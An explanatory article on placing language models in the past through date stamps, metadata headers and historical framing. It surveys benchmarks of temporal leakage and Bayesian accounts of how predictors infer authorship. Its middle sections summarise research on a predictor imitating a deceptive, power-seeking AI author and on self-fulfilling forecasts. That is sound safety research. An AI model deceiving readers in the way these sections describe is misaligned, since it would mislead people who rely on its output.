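# Date Stamps and Historical Framing as Ways of Placing Language Models in the Past

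## What it means to place a language model in the past

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Most users want answers that fit the present, but some want answers that fit the past. They can use temporal conditioning, which means giving a model text that implies a particular time so that its output fits that time. The text might be a date in 1995, the publication details of an old newspaper or the first paragraphs of an old document, and the model will often write as if from that time. This is difficult because the model has already been trained on text about later events, and a prompt does not undo that training.

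### How a model predicts text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small predictions:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

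Training sets these probabilities. The developer runs the model over a very large collection of documents and adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that came next in the text more probable.

Years and dates affect a language model's predictions as any other words do. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models phrases of the form "In 1960 there", with years from 1950 to 2050. Past years make "was" or "were" the likely next word, and later years favour "is", "are" or "will". In every model, these five words together received over 90% of the probability on average. The pattern comes from how people use years and verbs together, not from a programmed rule about tense.

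A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts writing, and every token it produces depends on that text. In a finished product, the provider usually places a standing text, called a system prompt, before the user's message. Claude's apps supply the current date this way at the start of every conversation, according to *System prompts*, a page by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The prompt printed in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024) contains the current date and the date of the last update to the model's knowledge, August 2023. This second date is the model's knowledge cutoff, after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic instructs Claude in this prompt to answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would when talking to someone from the current date.

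A model can be wrong about events that predate its training cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the system prompt for Claude 4.6 still had to state that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025. The blogger Willison explained that the model would otherwise deny it. A system prompt can also supply news from after the cutoff. The prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes a suspension of two other Claude models in June 2026 and notes that Claude knows about it only from that notice. A paragraph in a prompt is therefore enough to add knowledge, but placing a model in the past requires excluding knowledge, and a prompt can only try to stop the model from using what it already knows.

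Models also differ in how they respond to a prompt. A base model has learned only to predict text, so the user has to write text that the answer would naturally continue. To find out what year a base model would name, van Adrichem and colleagues used openings such as "Story: The year is". An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests and answer as an assistant, so a plain instruction is enough. A reasoning model has learned to write out intermediate steps before its answer, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Later knowledge can show in those steps as well as in the answer.

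### Working out when a document was written

A camera records its frames in order. A training collection has no such order: a newspaper page from 1995 may sit beside a blog post from 2015 and a novel from 1890, and many texts carry no date at all. Predicting the next word well still takes some estimate of when the author was writing, since prices, office-holders and vocabulary all depend on it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe the time of the data as a hidden variable that the model has to estimate. With t standing for a possible time of writing, an ideal predictor's output would satisfy

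P(next token | prompt) = Σₜ P(t | prompt) × P(next token | prompt, t)

Under the formula, a model's prediction should be an average over possible dates, weighted by how well each date fits the prompt. A real model need not compute this average explicitly. An article that opens "The President yesterday" fits many decades. "President Clinton" narrows the range mostly to the 1990s, and a sentence explaining to readers what the World Wide Web is narrows it further. An explicit date alone moves most of the weight onto a single year.

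A date stamp is only a clue to when a text was written. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "observation conditional" for a condition on what a predictor sees, such as a dated text, rather than on a fact about the world. A page headed "March 1995" could come from a later novel or an anniversary feature. The link between dates and contents may also be weak. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest that missing timestamps in the training data may be one reason models fail to keep to an instructed date.

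### Six ways to ask for an article from 1995

Suppose a user wants a newspaper article from March 1995 about shopping from home. The prompt can include a date stamp, which is any explicit date, or period metadata, such as the publication, author or year. It can also use historical framing, which places the model in the past through a document's format, style or described setting, with or without a date. The common techniques combine these three in different ways.

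| Technique | What the user writes |
|---|---|
| Bare dateline | "CHICAGO, March 14, 1995 –" |
| Metadata header | "Source: Chicago daily newspaper. Section: Business. Date: March 14, 1995. Author: staff reporter." |
| Document format with period prose | The headline, byline and first paragraphs of a real article from that month, left unfinished |
| "As of" question | "As of March 1995, how do people shop from home?" |
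| Prompted cutoff | "Use only information available before March 14, 1995. Write an article about shopping from home." |
| Role | "You are an editor in 1995. Write an article about shopping from home." |

The dateline specifies a day and a city but not the newspaper, author or subject. It suits a base model, whose training data include many articles that begin with one.

A metadata header specifies more of the situation than a date does, and the other details sometimes matter more than the year. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a "metadata frame" to each of its 866 benchmark questions on English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. One frame describes a 1922 history of education in India by Baman Das Basu, a physician, nationalist and historian. The question is how central the British official Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education there. Basu's book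 credits Indians themselves, while a colonial commission's 1882 report describes Macaulay's advocacy as decisive. A model given only "1922" would have little reason to prefer Basu's view.

Passages of period prose show a model the vocabulary and sentence length of the time and what an author would leave unexplained, which a label cannot list. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a paragraph on film projection from an early twentieth-century book. Their system prompt named the year 1913 and asked for a continuation in the same style. Combining a date with a period passage is common in practice, but it makes it harder to attribute a result to either technique.

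An "as of" question sets the date of the facts but leaves the speaker in the present. A historian in 2026 can correctly describe how people shopped as of 1995 while knowing what came next. "Assume today is March 14, 1995" moves the speaker to that date too, but does not state what the speaker cannot know. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes that wording as implicit and contrasts it with the explicit instruction "Use only information available before" a given date.

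The explicit version is a prompted cutoff, an instruction to answer as if nothing after the stated date were known. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, quote a short form that tells the model to assume it is an AI with a cutoff of December 31, 2020. Gao and colleagues wrote longer versions, which set the end of the model's memory at the last day of the previous year and forbid later information, even when it seems obvious. If the date is moved back to 1995, such wording describes an AI assistant whose knowledge stops in 1994, which never existed. It also includes no instructions about style.

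A role gives the model a person to play, with a job, an outlook and an audience. The 2026 benchmark is concerned with roles such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s". The role doesn't specify the limits of what that person could know, so the model has to supply them.

### Three levels of success

At the lowest level, the model states the right date. This is easy to achieve but shows little, because a model can state a year without using verb tenses that fit it. When van Adrichem and colleagues specified a year in the prompt, models reported that year in 94.6% of cases across 351 target years, but the year implied by their verb tenses in the "In 1960 there" test matched it in only 1.7%.

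A stricter requirement is that the output contain nothing from after the stated date. Output that openly states something later is called explicit leakage. Ding and colleagues formally require every fact f in the answer to satisfy τ(f) ≤ t_c, where τ(f) is the time at which f became verifiable and t_c is the cutoff. An article headed March 1995 that mentions Google, founded in 1998, fails this requirement even though its date is right. So do answers that Ding and colleagues describe, in which models asked about Twitter as of May 2015 mention Elon Musk's purchase of the company and its new name, X. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens found that some of their outputs had the correct date but contained disclaimers of the form "in 1914, it is not yet known that" something is so, which no writer in 1914 could have produced.

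At the highest level, later knowledge does not shape the answer at all. If it shapes the answer without being mentioned, that is implicit leakage. The 1995 article might mention nothing later than March 1995 and still single out the one shopping scheme of the day that later succeeded. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "surface compliance" for the apparent absence of later knowledge in such text. In one example, a Gemini model was told to use only knowledge from before January 2023 to estimate the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 1, 2024. Its written reasoning cited only past wars and suggested an anchor of 10 to 20%, but it answered 4%, which was closer to the actual outcome of no ceasefire.

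That example also shows why implicit leakage is hard to establish, since a careful forecaster with no later knowledge might have said 4% too. Li and colleagues therefore compare scores over hundreds of questions, some settled before the models' cutoffs and some after. A score above chance does not prove a leak either, because dates and eras carry some information of their own. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked about economic growth at that time. Models whose training text all came from before the outcome still scored up to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

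### Who wants this, and how far back

People who test forecasting ability need the highest level. Testing a model on future events means waiting for them to happen, perhaps for years. Questions about past events can be scored at once, but the newest and best models have seen the most answers in training, so they have the fewest usable questions. If an instruction could make a model disregard those answers, decades of past events could serve as test questions. Economists face the same problem when they give a model a 2021 statement from the US central bank, because the model's training data may include the inflation of 2022.

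Historians and social scientists want to simulate the written culture of a period and experiment on it. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens give the example of the New Woman novel, a genre that may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. Researchers could fine-tune a model (train it further on a chosen set of texts) with and without those novels and compare the answers. For this purpose, an anachronism can be a fact, word, attitude or style that does not belong to the period. Some safety researchers instead want a model to predict text written by people rather than by powerful AI systems. They have considered giving the model a date before such systems existed, to make a human author more likely.

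"Before modern AI" can mean 1913 or 2015, and the two dates test a model differently. For 1913, almost everything has to change. Alsace was part of Germany, reference works often attributed beriberi to a fungus, and an author could describe sunrise on the moon in rich colours because nobody had seen a photograph of a world without air. A model can avoid every later fact and still sound wrong for the period. Prose from 2015 reads much like prose from today, so style gives the model few clues and few chances to err. The difficulty is leaving out what happened after 2015 to the same companies, politicians and technologies. A 1913 date also limits what a user can ask for more than a 2015 date does, since an author in 1913 could not write about software.

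Studies that span both ends may test only part of this. Asai and colleagues use 900 events from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, but they only ask whether a named event has ever occurred. A model could answer correctly for the year 1300 and still be unable to write text that fits that year.

Temporal conditioning also differs from training a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on historical text with a cutoff of 1913. If the filtering of its documents worked, TypewriterLM has little or no later knowledge to suppress, whereas a prompted modern model still has all of that knowledge. Researchers use models trained on old text as a comparison, but an imperfect one, because these models have usually been trained on far less text than the modern models they are compared with.

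## Why a past date might work, and what a predictor may infer instead

A modern model keeps its later knowledge whatever date the prompt gives, so a past date can help only by changing which parts of that knowledge the model uses. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect such a change. They treat a language model as a predictor that infers what sort of world would have produced the text so far, then continues it accordingly. A 1995 date would then be a clue about where the text came from. By the same reasoning, the date can also fail, because the predictor may infer some other explanation for a page headed 1995.

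### The world behind the text

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show next. Such a system needs some model of the room, including the parts out of shot, and some model of the camera. For a language model, the "camera" is the process in which people write about events, some of the writing reaches the internet, and a developer collects and filters it into training data. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant matters.

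In this picture a prompt is evidence, and what the predictor infers from it depends on the information it already has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a prompt in which Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model trained on little information about him might infer that he was going home to his family, while one whose training data showed that he grew up there might infer that there had been an earthquake. The two models would then continue the same prompt differently.

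Two blog posts from 2022, Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* and Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, had already set out parts of this reasoning. Jose stresses that a model ranks continuations by how likely they are, not by how well they serve a purpose. If a prompt asks for a lot of paperclips, the likely continuation is that someone goes to a shop and buys them. Similarly, a model with a 1995 date in its prompt produces whatever text would probably follow that date in its training data, which may not be a faithful article from 1995.

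### Why the author might be an AI

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to use predictors for research on making AI systems safe. A capable enough predictor might write the paper that a talented human researcher would have written. But the most likely author of a brilliant paper may not be human. They give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, exceptional human players had most likely played it. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. The date alone would change the inference about who played the game, even if the moves were identical.

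The author matters because a good prediction reproduces what the author would have written. If the predicted author is an AI system that deceives people to gain power, an accurate prediction of its research paper could deceive readers, even if the predictor has no goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues expected this problem to grow as AI systems wrote more of the internet and as excellence in more kinds of work became evidence of an AI author.

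They saw an early sign of it in text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. It wrote a short article on the future of AI and ended by saying that an AI writer had written the article. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had already trained the model to follow instructions, which may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI. When the line about authorship came at the start of the article, the model filled in the name Sophia.

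A user can try to make a human author more likely by describing a world with less AI in it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a solar flare, a disaster that destroys chip factories or a long slump in AI research. But if the story is unlikely, a predictor may assign a higher probability to another explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the disaster in the prompt and 1 in 1,000 to a hostile AI that already exists and could fake reports of the disaster. The hostile AI is then ten times more probable than the disaster. Moving the date back should lower the second probability, since a powerful AI is much less likely to be behind a text from 1995.

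### Two ways to predict the past

One option is to train a model only on old data and ask it about the time up to the present. This keeps later knowledge out, but Jermyn warned in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022) that there is probably too little text to train on if the data end before the internet.

The alternative is to train on everything and use the prompt to place the model in the past. This needs no special model, and anyone can try it with a date stamp. A user can also describe a past that never happened, in which AI did not develop and human research continued for much longer. In a prompt Jermyn wrote, humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances and spends 2% of world output on AI safety. These arrangements last for 2,000 years. In the year 4000, researchers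 produce a textbook on how to build safe AI, and other people spend a century checking it. The prompt ends where the text of the textbook would begin.

Hubinger and colleagues had a second reason to prefer the past. A forecast can bring about what it predicts, as when a forecast of falling share prices causes people to sell. A prediction about 1995 cannot change 1995, so a model cannot make it come true by influencing its readers. This protection depends on the model correctly identifying the present as the time it is running, so a prompt such as "today is March 14, 1995" could weaken it if the model treated that as the current date.

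The main objection is that the model's training data include what really happened. Hubinger and colleagues consider a prompt that reports a nuclear war in 2020, given to a model whose training data run to 2022. The model could continue as if the war had taken place, which is what the user wants. It could also infer that the report is fiction, or that a deceptive superintelligence has manipulated the past. They consider this method fairly dangerous unless the user understands well what the model infers.

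A model might also disregard the counterfactual part of a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues suggest testing this with an excerpt from an electromagnetism textbook in which space has seven dimensions. The model might work out the correct physics for seven dimensions, switch to science fiction, or continue the ordinary textbook as if the number were a misprint. In his follow-up post, Jermyn worried that if a prompt described a past without an industrial revolution, aeroplanes might still appear later because they are so common in the training data. He therefore assumed for the rest of that post that models could not handle counterfactual pasts at all.

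In the discussion of Jermyn's first post, one commenter argued that a strange enough history would most probably come from a world where a deceptive AI had staged it. A reply asked why that should be more likely than people having behaved strangely. The answer depends on the probabilities that a particular model assigns, which neither side had measured.

These objections apply much less to a request for an ordinary article from March 1995. Such an article contradicts nothing in the training data, so it can be explained without a hoax or a hidden AI. But it would contain only what someone in 1995 could have written, which limits its use to safety researchers. To get research that nobody has done yet, they have to describe a past that differs from the real one, and each difference makes fiction or manipulation a better explanation.

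Some problems remain even with a well-chosen past. Predicted humans cannot do work that is beyond any conceivable group of humans. No prompt can reduce the probability of a hidden AI in the predicted world to zero. The model may also infer that the text is a prompt and write more of it.

### A worked example with a 1995 date

Historians and forecasters face a more ordinary problem than hostile AI, since someone may have written a page after the date it bears. For a page headed March 14, 1995, let G mean that it is a genuine text from 1995, and L that it is a later text bearing that date. Suppose the heading alone gives P(G) = 0.6 and P(L) = 0.4. All the numbers in this example are invented.

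Now suppose the prompt also contains a modern phrase that is ten times likelier under L than under G. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | phrase) = (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10) ≈ 0.13

If the prompt instead contains a period detail that is five times likelier under G, such as an order form to return by fax, then

P(G | detail) = (0.6 × 5) / (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.88

With both clues, and assuming that each is independent of the other once the origin of the text is fixed,

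P(G | both) = (0.6 × 5) / (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10) ≈ 0.43

A user who adds a good period detail and one careless modern phrase therefore does worse than with the date alone.

The model's output is a mixture of the two cases:

P(next text | prompt) = P(G | prompt) × P(next text | prompt, G) + P(L | prompt) × P(next text | prompt, L)

Anachronisms come from the second term. Suppose a genuine text never mentions a later fact, while each sentence of a later text has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that a 40-sentence article mentions at least one later fact is then P(L) × (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), or about 0.87 × P(L).

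| Clues in the prompt | P(G) | Later fact in the next sentence | Later fact somewhere in 40 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | 0.60 | 2.0% | 35% |
| Date and modern phrase | 0.13 | 4.3% | 76% |
| Date and period detail | 0.88 | 0.6% | 10% |
| Date and both clues | 0.43 | 2.9% | 50% |

The estimate also changes as the model writes, because each new sentence becomes part of the text it continues. Twenty sentences without a later fact raise P(G) from 0.6 to 0.81. A single later fact reduces it to zero, and the model then writes the rest of the article as a later text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related fault, in which models that act as agents treat their own actions as evidence of observations that never took place. Similarly, a model that includes a later fact in a dated article by chance could treat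 it as evidence that the article was written later.

Implicit leakage fits the example too. A later writer can leave out every later fact and still be guided by hindsight, so an article that appears to contain none is still compatible with L.

The example also suggests a weakness in prompted cutoffs. No newspaper in 1995 printed the instruction "Use only information available before March 14, 1995", so for a pure predictor those words are evidence that someone wrote the page later. Similarly, a later writer pretending to be in 1914 might produce the "not yet known" disclaimers that Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens found.

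Real models learn about 1995 partly from text written later, so even a model that fully treats 1995 as the present could include later ideas in its output.

### Date and web-address tags

A prompt that names the *New York Times* may not produce a real article from the newspaper, because a novelist or a forger can also write its name. Hubinger and colleagues would instead specify that the article appeared at nytimes.com. They propose that developers add a specially marked block to every training document, giving its date and web address in random order and placed at a random point in the text. A user could then put a date in the block to request text from that time. Researchers could also insert an empty block after any passage and see what date and address the model predicts for it. For the 1995 page, this would show how closely the model's prediction matches the heading.

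Hubinger and colleagues mainly wanted these tags to request text from the future, but the reasoning also applies to the past. The tags must be genuine in training because they become less useful as false ones become more common. If one tag in 1,000 is wrong, the modern phrase from the example lowers P(G) only from 0.999 to 0.99. If one in ten is wrong, the same phrase lowers it from 0.9 to 0.47. They want developers to commit to genuine tags and to make that commitment as obvious to the model as possible. A user could still write a false tag in a prompt, as long as false tags never appear in training.

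Even then, a tag remains an observation conditional. Developers can get dates wrong, and a web address may show where someone reposted an old article. The model may also have read that people write prompts with invented tags. A false tag in a prompt should still work as well as a true one if the model predicts only its training documents. If it instead predicts any text of a similar kind, wherever it occurs, it may treat the tag as just another part of a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues did not know which kind of predictor training would produce, and other researchers ran the experiments with date-tagged training.

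### Informal tests on GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues tested future dates on the models of their time. They gave text-davinci-002 newspaper excerpts and asked whether each was authentic. The model often labeled an article inauthentic when it was dated after 2022, even if it had labeled the same article authentic with an earlier date and the text contained no obvious clue to the year. The effect did not grow steadily with later dates, and the model might label an article inauthentic when it was dated 2050 but authentic when it was dated 2100.

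The model also missed contradictions between dates and contents. It accepted an article on the Democrats' success in the US midterm elections when it was dated to odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and an article on snow in New York dated July. Unlike the predictor in the Bayesian example, which weighs the date against everything else on the page, this model responded to the date but apparently did not use some of the evidence against it.

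Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5 treated text from the future as fiction. They also noticed that when it wrote under a future date, it tended to use "today" for the actual present. They gave no counts, and developers have long since replaced the models they observed. A model's judgement about whether a dated text is authentic may also differ from what it would write under that date.

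They withdrew a version of one example that used a future date, after further tests convinced them that the date's effect was not clearly real. The example gave text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3.5 model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". With the title alone, the model began by explaining that no single solution exists. The later version replaced the date with the words "ARC Technical Report", after a research organisation, and the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution.

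### Whether the argument fits instruction-tuned models

The argument so far is about base models, but most people use instruction-tuned ones. Developers often produce these through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Under what Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the tuned model is still a predictor, with a condition such as "the following text is helpful" built in. They judge this plausible but uncertain, and worry that RLHF could instead produce an agent that pursues reward.

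There is some mathematical support for the hypothesis. In *Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning* (2022), Jermyn sets out a result by Korbak, Perez and Buckley. Let π(x) be the probability that the original model gives to a text x, r(x) the reward for that text, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. If training runs to its ideal end point, the new probabilities are

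π′(x) ∝ π(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. Prose that sounds like 1995 would keep much of its probability unless the reward counted against it, as it might well do if raters preferred accurate and current answers. Actual training also departs from the formula. Hubinger and colleagues point out that tuned models often settle on a narrow range of answers, which should not happen if training reached the formula's ideal end point.

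Jermyn's post also explains that a prompt fixes only particular words, so it can't guarantee a property of the whole text, such as "never involves violence". "Uses nothing learned after March 1995" is also such a property. Fine-tuning can reward the property directly, but it may be unclear which condition the model infers from the reward. A model rewarded for sounding like 1995 might learn to predict authors from 1995, or to predict modern writers who imitate them well.

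Evidence since 2023 favours part of the argument. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, writes that purely predictive training has continued to produce predictors rather than agents, even in much larger models. He adds that the main problem of this kind in practice has been misaligned personas, harmful characters that a model takes on. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview, the researcher Owain Evans thinks fine-tuning can change which character a model is playing even when every training example looks harmless. The model combines small clues with what it learned earlier and infers a whole character or worldview. This resembles a predictor inferring an author from a page, except that the clues come from training.

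None of this tests past dates, and few people have followed up the original argument. Rubi Hudson, one of Hubinger's co-authors, later wrote in *The Case for Predictive Models* that reactions were mostly positive but that the ideas were largely not taken up. Hubinger replied that he still considered the paper's main problems very relevant, especially the problem of a predictor imitating a deceptive AI. Hudson also points out that adding a little software to generate actions and evaluate their outcomes turns a predictor into an agent, so a developer would have to choose to use it only for prediction.

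If instruction-tuned models work by inferring a character, any character suggested by a date has to compete with the assistant they already play. Nearly all of their assistant training favors treating a question about March 1995 as addressed to a present-day assistant, not to someone living in 1995. The same date might therefore lead a base model to write as if it were 1995, whereas an instruction-tuned model might write about 1995 from the present.

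## Questions put to models that are told to stop at a past date

The most direct way to test whether a model keeps to a past date is to state the date in the prompt and ask a question whose answer has since changed. A model that keeps to the date gives the old answer. Researchers have built several large sets of such questions, mostly for instruction-tuned models from 2024 and 2025. Those models usually gave the old answer when the question named the thing that had changed, but did so much less often when it concerned a consequence of an event after the stated date.

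### Presidents, TikTok and the Tokyo Olympics

Gao and colleagues tested prompted cutoffs with 1,667 questions in three sets.

The Factual set has 675 questions about facts that a specific event changed in 1960 or later. In one, the model has to name the US president as of a 2022 cutoff. The correct answer is Joe Biden, but a model that ignores the cutoff answers Donald Trump.

The Semantic set has 303 words that have appeared or gained a new meaning since 2000. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean an imitation of a clock's ticking rather than a video platform.

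The Counterfactual set has 689 questions about the consequences of later events. In one, the model is given a cutoff of 2018 and has to name the year of the Tokyo Olympics. It should answer 2020, the scheduled year, because nobody in 2018 knew about the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021. Gao and colleagues did not mention such events in the questions.

The prompted cutoff has two versions, and both allow the model to write only the answer. The first restricts the model to what was public before the cutoff and tells it to think silently. The second lets it think step by step internally but forbids it to reason about any event or trend after the cutoff.

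For the Factual and Counterfactual sets, the model chose between two answers, one that fits its real knowledge cutoff and one that fits the prompted cutoff. Gao and colleagues counted a success if the model changed its answer when given the cutoff prompt.

For the Semantic set, the model wrote a definition. A second model turned texts into lists of numbers, so that Gao and colleagues could calculate how similar the definition was to the earlier and later meanings. If o is the definition, e the earlier meaning and l the later one, the score is

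s(o) = cos(o, e) / (cos(o, e) + cos(o, l))

where cos is a standard measure of similarity. The prompt succeeded if it raised s.

Together, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o averaged 82.5% success on the Factual set, 70.0% on the Semantic set and 19.2% on the Counterfactual set. Two reasoning models did far better on the Counterfactual set but had no consistent advantage on the other two. The ranges below cover the two prompts.

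| Model | Factual | Semantic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84–85% | 67% | 70–72% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89–90% | 57–62% | 48–53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76–82% | 57–58% | 13–15% |
| GPT-4o | 86–87% | 69–75% | 14–20% |

### Why a consequence is harder than a fact

The question about the president is easy to connect to the cutoff because the training data include many texts from 2022 that name Biden as president.

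The Olympics question is harder because the model has to recognise that the pandemic delayed the Games to 2021 and came after the cutoff, then work out what people in 2018 expected. The question contains no hint of the pandemic, and a model that only recalls when the Games took place will answer 2021.

Gao and colleagues explain the higher scores by saying that a reasoning model can go through these steps before it answers. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model, and R1 succeeded about five times as often as V3. The advantage may depend on the prompt, and other researchers have since tried more prompts on the same questions.

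### What a changed answer leaves open

A changed answer shows that the prompt had an effect, but the model may still have used information from after the stated date. If a question offers two options, the model can identify one as the later answer and pick the other.

The scoring also rewards models for answering "no". One Factual question is whether female athletes may compete in Olympic shooting events. With a cutoff of 1956, the expected answer changes from yes to no, so a model that answers "no" to everything once it has a cutoff would pass this item. Comparison questions whose answer is the same before and after the cutoff would expose such a model, but Gao and colleagues describe none.

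Another item appears to have the wrong answer key. The question is whether Greenland is part of the European Economic Community, and the cutoff is 1970. The answer is again expected to change from "yes" to "no". But Greenland joined with Denmark in 1973 and left in 1985, so a well-informed model should answer "no" both times, which would be scored as a failure.

The Semantic score has similar weaknesses. For "deepfake" with a cutoff of 2018, the expected answer is "No clear definition", so a model can pass by claiming not to know the word. Any increase in s also counts as a success, even one from 0.40 to 0.41.

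Failures are often easier to interpret. A model that still gives 2021 as the year of the Olympics has used later knowledge. Other Counterfactual items are less clear. For a 2021 forecast of NVIDIA's share price in 2023, the expected answer is "gradual growth", because the boom that followed ChatGPT had not happened yet. But an optimistic analyst in 2021 could have predicted faster growth.

### Matching facts to dates

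To keep to a date, a model must know roughly which facts belong before it and which after. Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested this in 18 models with TimeStress. The dataset contains 2,003 well-known facts that were true for a limited period, such as Barack Obama's presidency from January 2009 to January 2017.

For each fact, they compared the probability of the same answer after a correct date and after an incorrect one. The model wins a comparison if, for example,

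P("Barack Obama" | "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?") > P("Barack Obama" | "In 1998, who was the president of the USA?")

Each fact had on average 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones. Some were years, some were months and some were full dates.

The top five models won between 78% and 87% of comparisons, but models rarely won every comparison for a given fact. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B did so most often, for 11% of facts, or 17% with years alone. Most of the others did so for 3% of facts or fewer. Models therefore have a fair general sense of when a fact was true, but they lose at least one comparison for almost every fact.

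Some of the misleading dates were far from the right period. Khodja and colleagues looked at facts for which a model ranked the correct date above an incorrect one in at least 95% of comparisons. Of the incorrect dates that still ranked above a correct one, 9% were separated from the period's midpoint by at least three times the period's length. For Obama's presidency, that would mean a date before 1989.

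Models also did not always carry knowledge from one date format to another. When the five most robust models scored perfectly on a fact with one format, such as years, they scored less than perfectly with another in 38% of cases. A model may therefore use somewhat different knowledge to answer a prompt containing "March 14, 1995" than one containing "1995", even when the exact day doesn't affect the answer.

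TimeStress suggests that some apparent leaks are dating errors. A model may mention something from 1997 in a 1995 article because it has the wrong year for that thing. TimeStress does not measure leakage itself, since it includes no instruction to ignore anything.

### Answering only from what was known

*Ex-ante* inference means answering only from what was known by a given date. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested it with four tasks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because a model can leak only information it has learned, in two of the tasks they first asked each question without a date and counted only the items the model answered correctly.

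The comparison covered several prompts. The plain one usually just placed the model at a date, and a second also told it not to use later information. In a third, called self-verification, the model checked its first answer for later knowledge and replaced the answer if necessary.

**Share prices.** Each model had to predict the share price of a large US technology company one year after the stated date. Liu and colleagues counted a prediction as a leak if it was within 3% of the real price. With the plain prompt, leakage was about 87% for both GPT-4o and Claude, and 36% for Gemini. Luck cannot explain this, because 54% of Claude's predictions were within 0.1% of the real price. The explicit instruction reduced leakage to 7% for GPT-4o, 44% for Claude and 6% for Gemini.

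They also compared the predictions with human analysts' forecasts. Under the explicit instruction, the average gap between GPT-4o's predictions and the analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $491, while Gemini's rose only from $78 to $85. GPT-4o avoided the real price partly by giving implausible prices, so its low leakage is less impressive than Gemini's.

One test asked the model for the exact date of one of about 300 unexpected events, such as the grounding of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* on January 13, 2012. The stated date was a week, a month or a year before the event, so the only correct response was to say it did not know. The table gives the leakage with the explicit instruction.

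| Model | One week before | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

Leakage was highest when the event was close to the stated date. Liu and colleagues suggest that models find it hard to tell whether a nearby event comes before or after that date. The questions are also odd, because each describes an event that has not yet happened on the stated date. Self-verification reduced Gemini's leakage to 20.0%, 7.1% and 3.8%, so it could often recognise the problem when it checked its answers.

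**Facts about a topic.** The model wrote five facts about the subject of a popular Wikipedia page. A fact counted as a leak if it appeared in the latest version of the page but not in the version from the cutoff date. Leakage was 10–15% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 19–24% for Claude, and the choice of prompt made little difference. Given a cutoff at the end of 2011, one model wrote that Facebook had gone public in May 2012. When asked to revise this, it added that the share sale had raised $16 billion.

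Each model was asked to list notable computer science papers from a given year, up to a date within that year. With the explicit instruction, GPT-4o included at least one paper from after that date in 86% of its lists, Claude in 81% and Gemini in 77%. GPT-4o and Claude made this error more often than with the plain prompt.

On average, about a third of the papers in a list came after the cutoff. If a model did not take the month into account, about half of its papers would fall after a mid-year cutoff, so the models did only somewhat better than that. This fits the trouble models had with precise dates in TimeStress.

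Self-verification halved the leakage rates of Claude and Gemini but hardly changed GPT-4o's. Although about 80% of GPT-4o's lists contained a leak, only 44 of its 294 checks detected leakage, while 161 detected none and the rest failed.

### Questions about AI and computing

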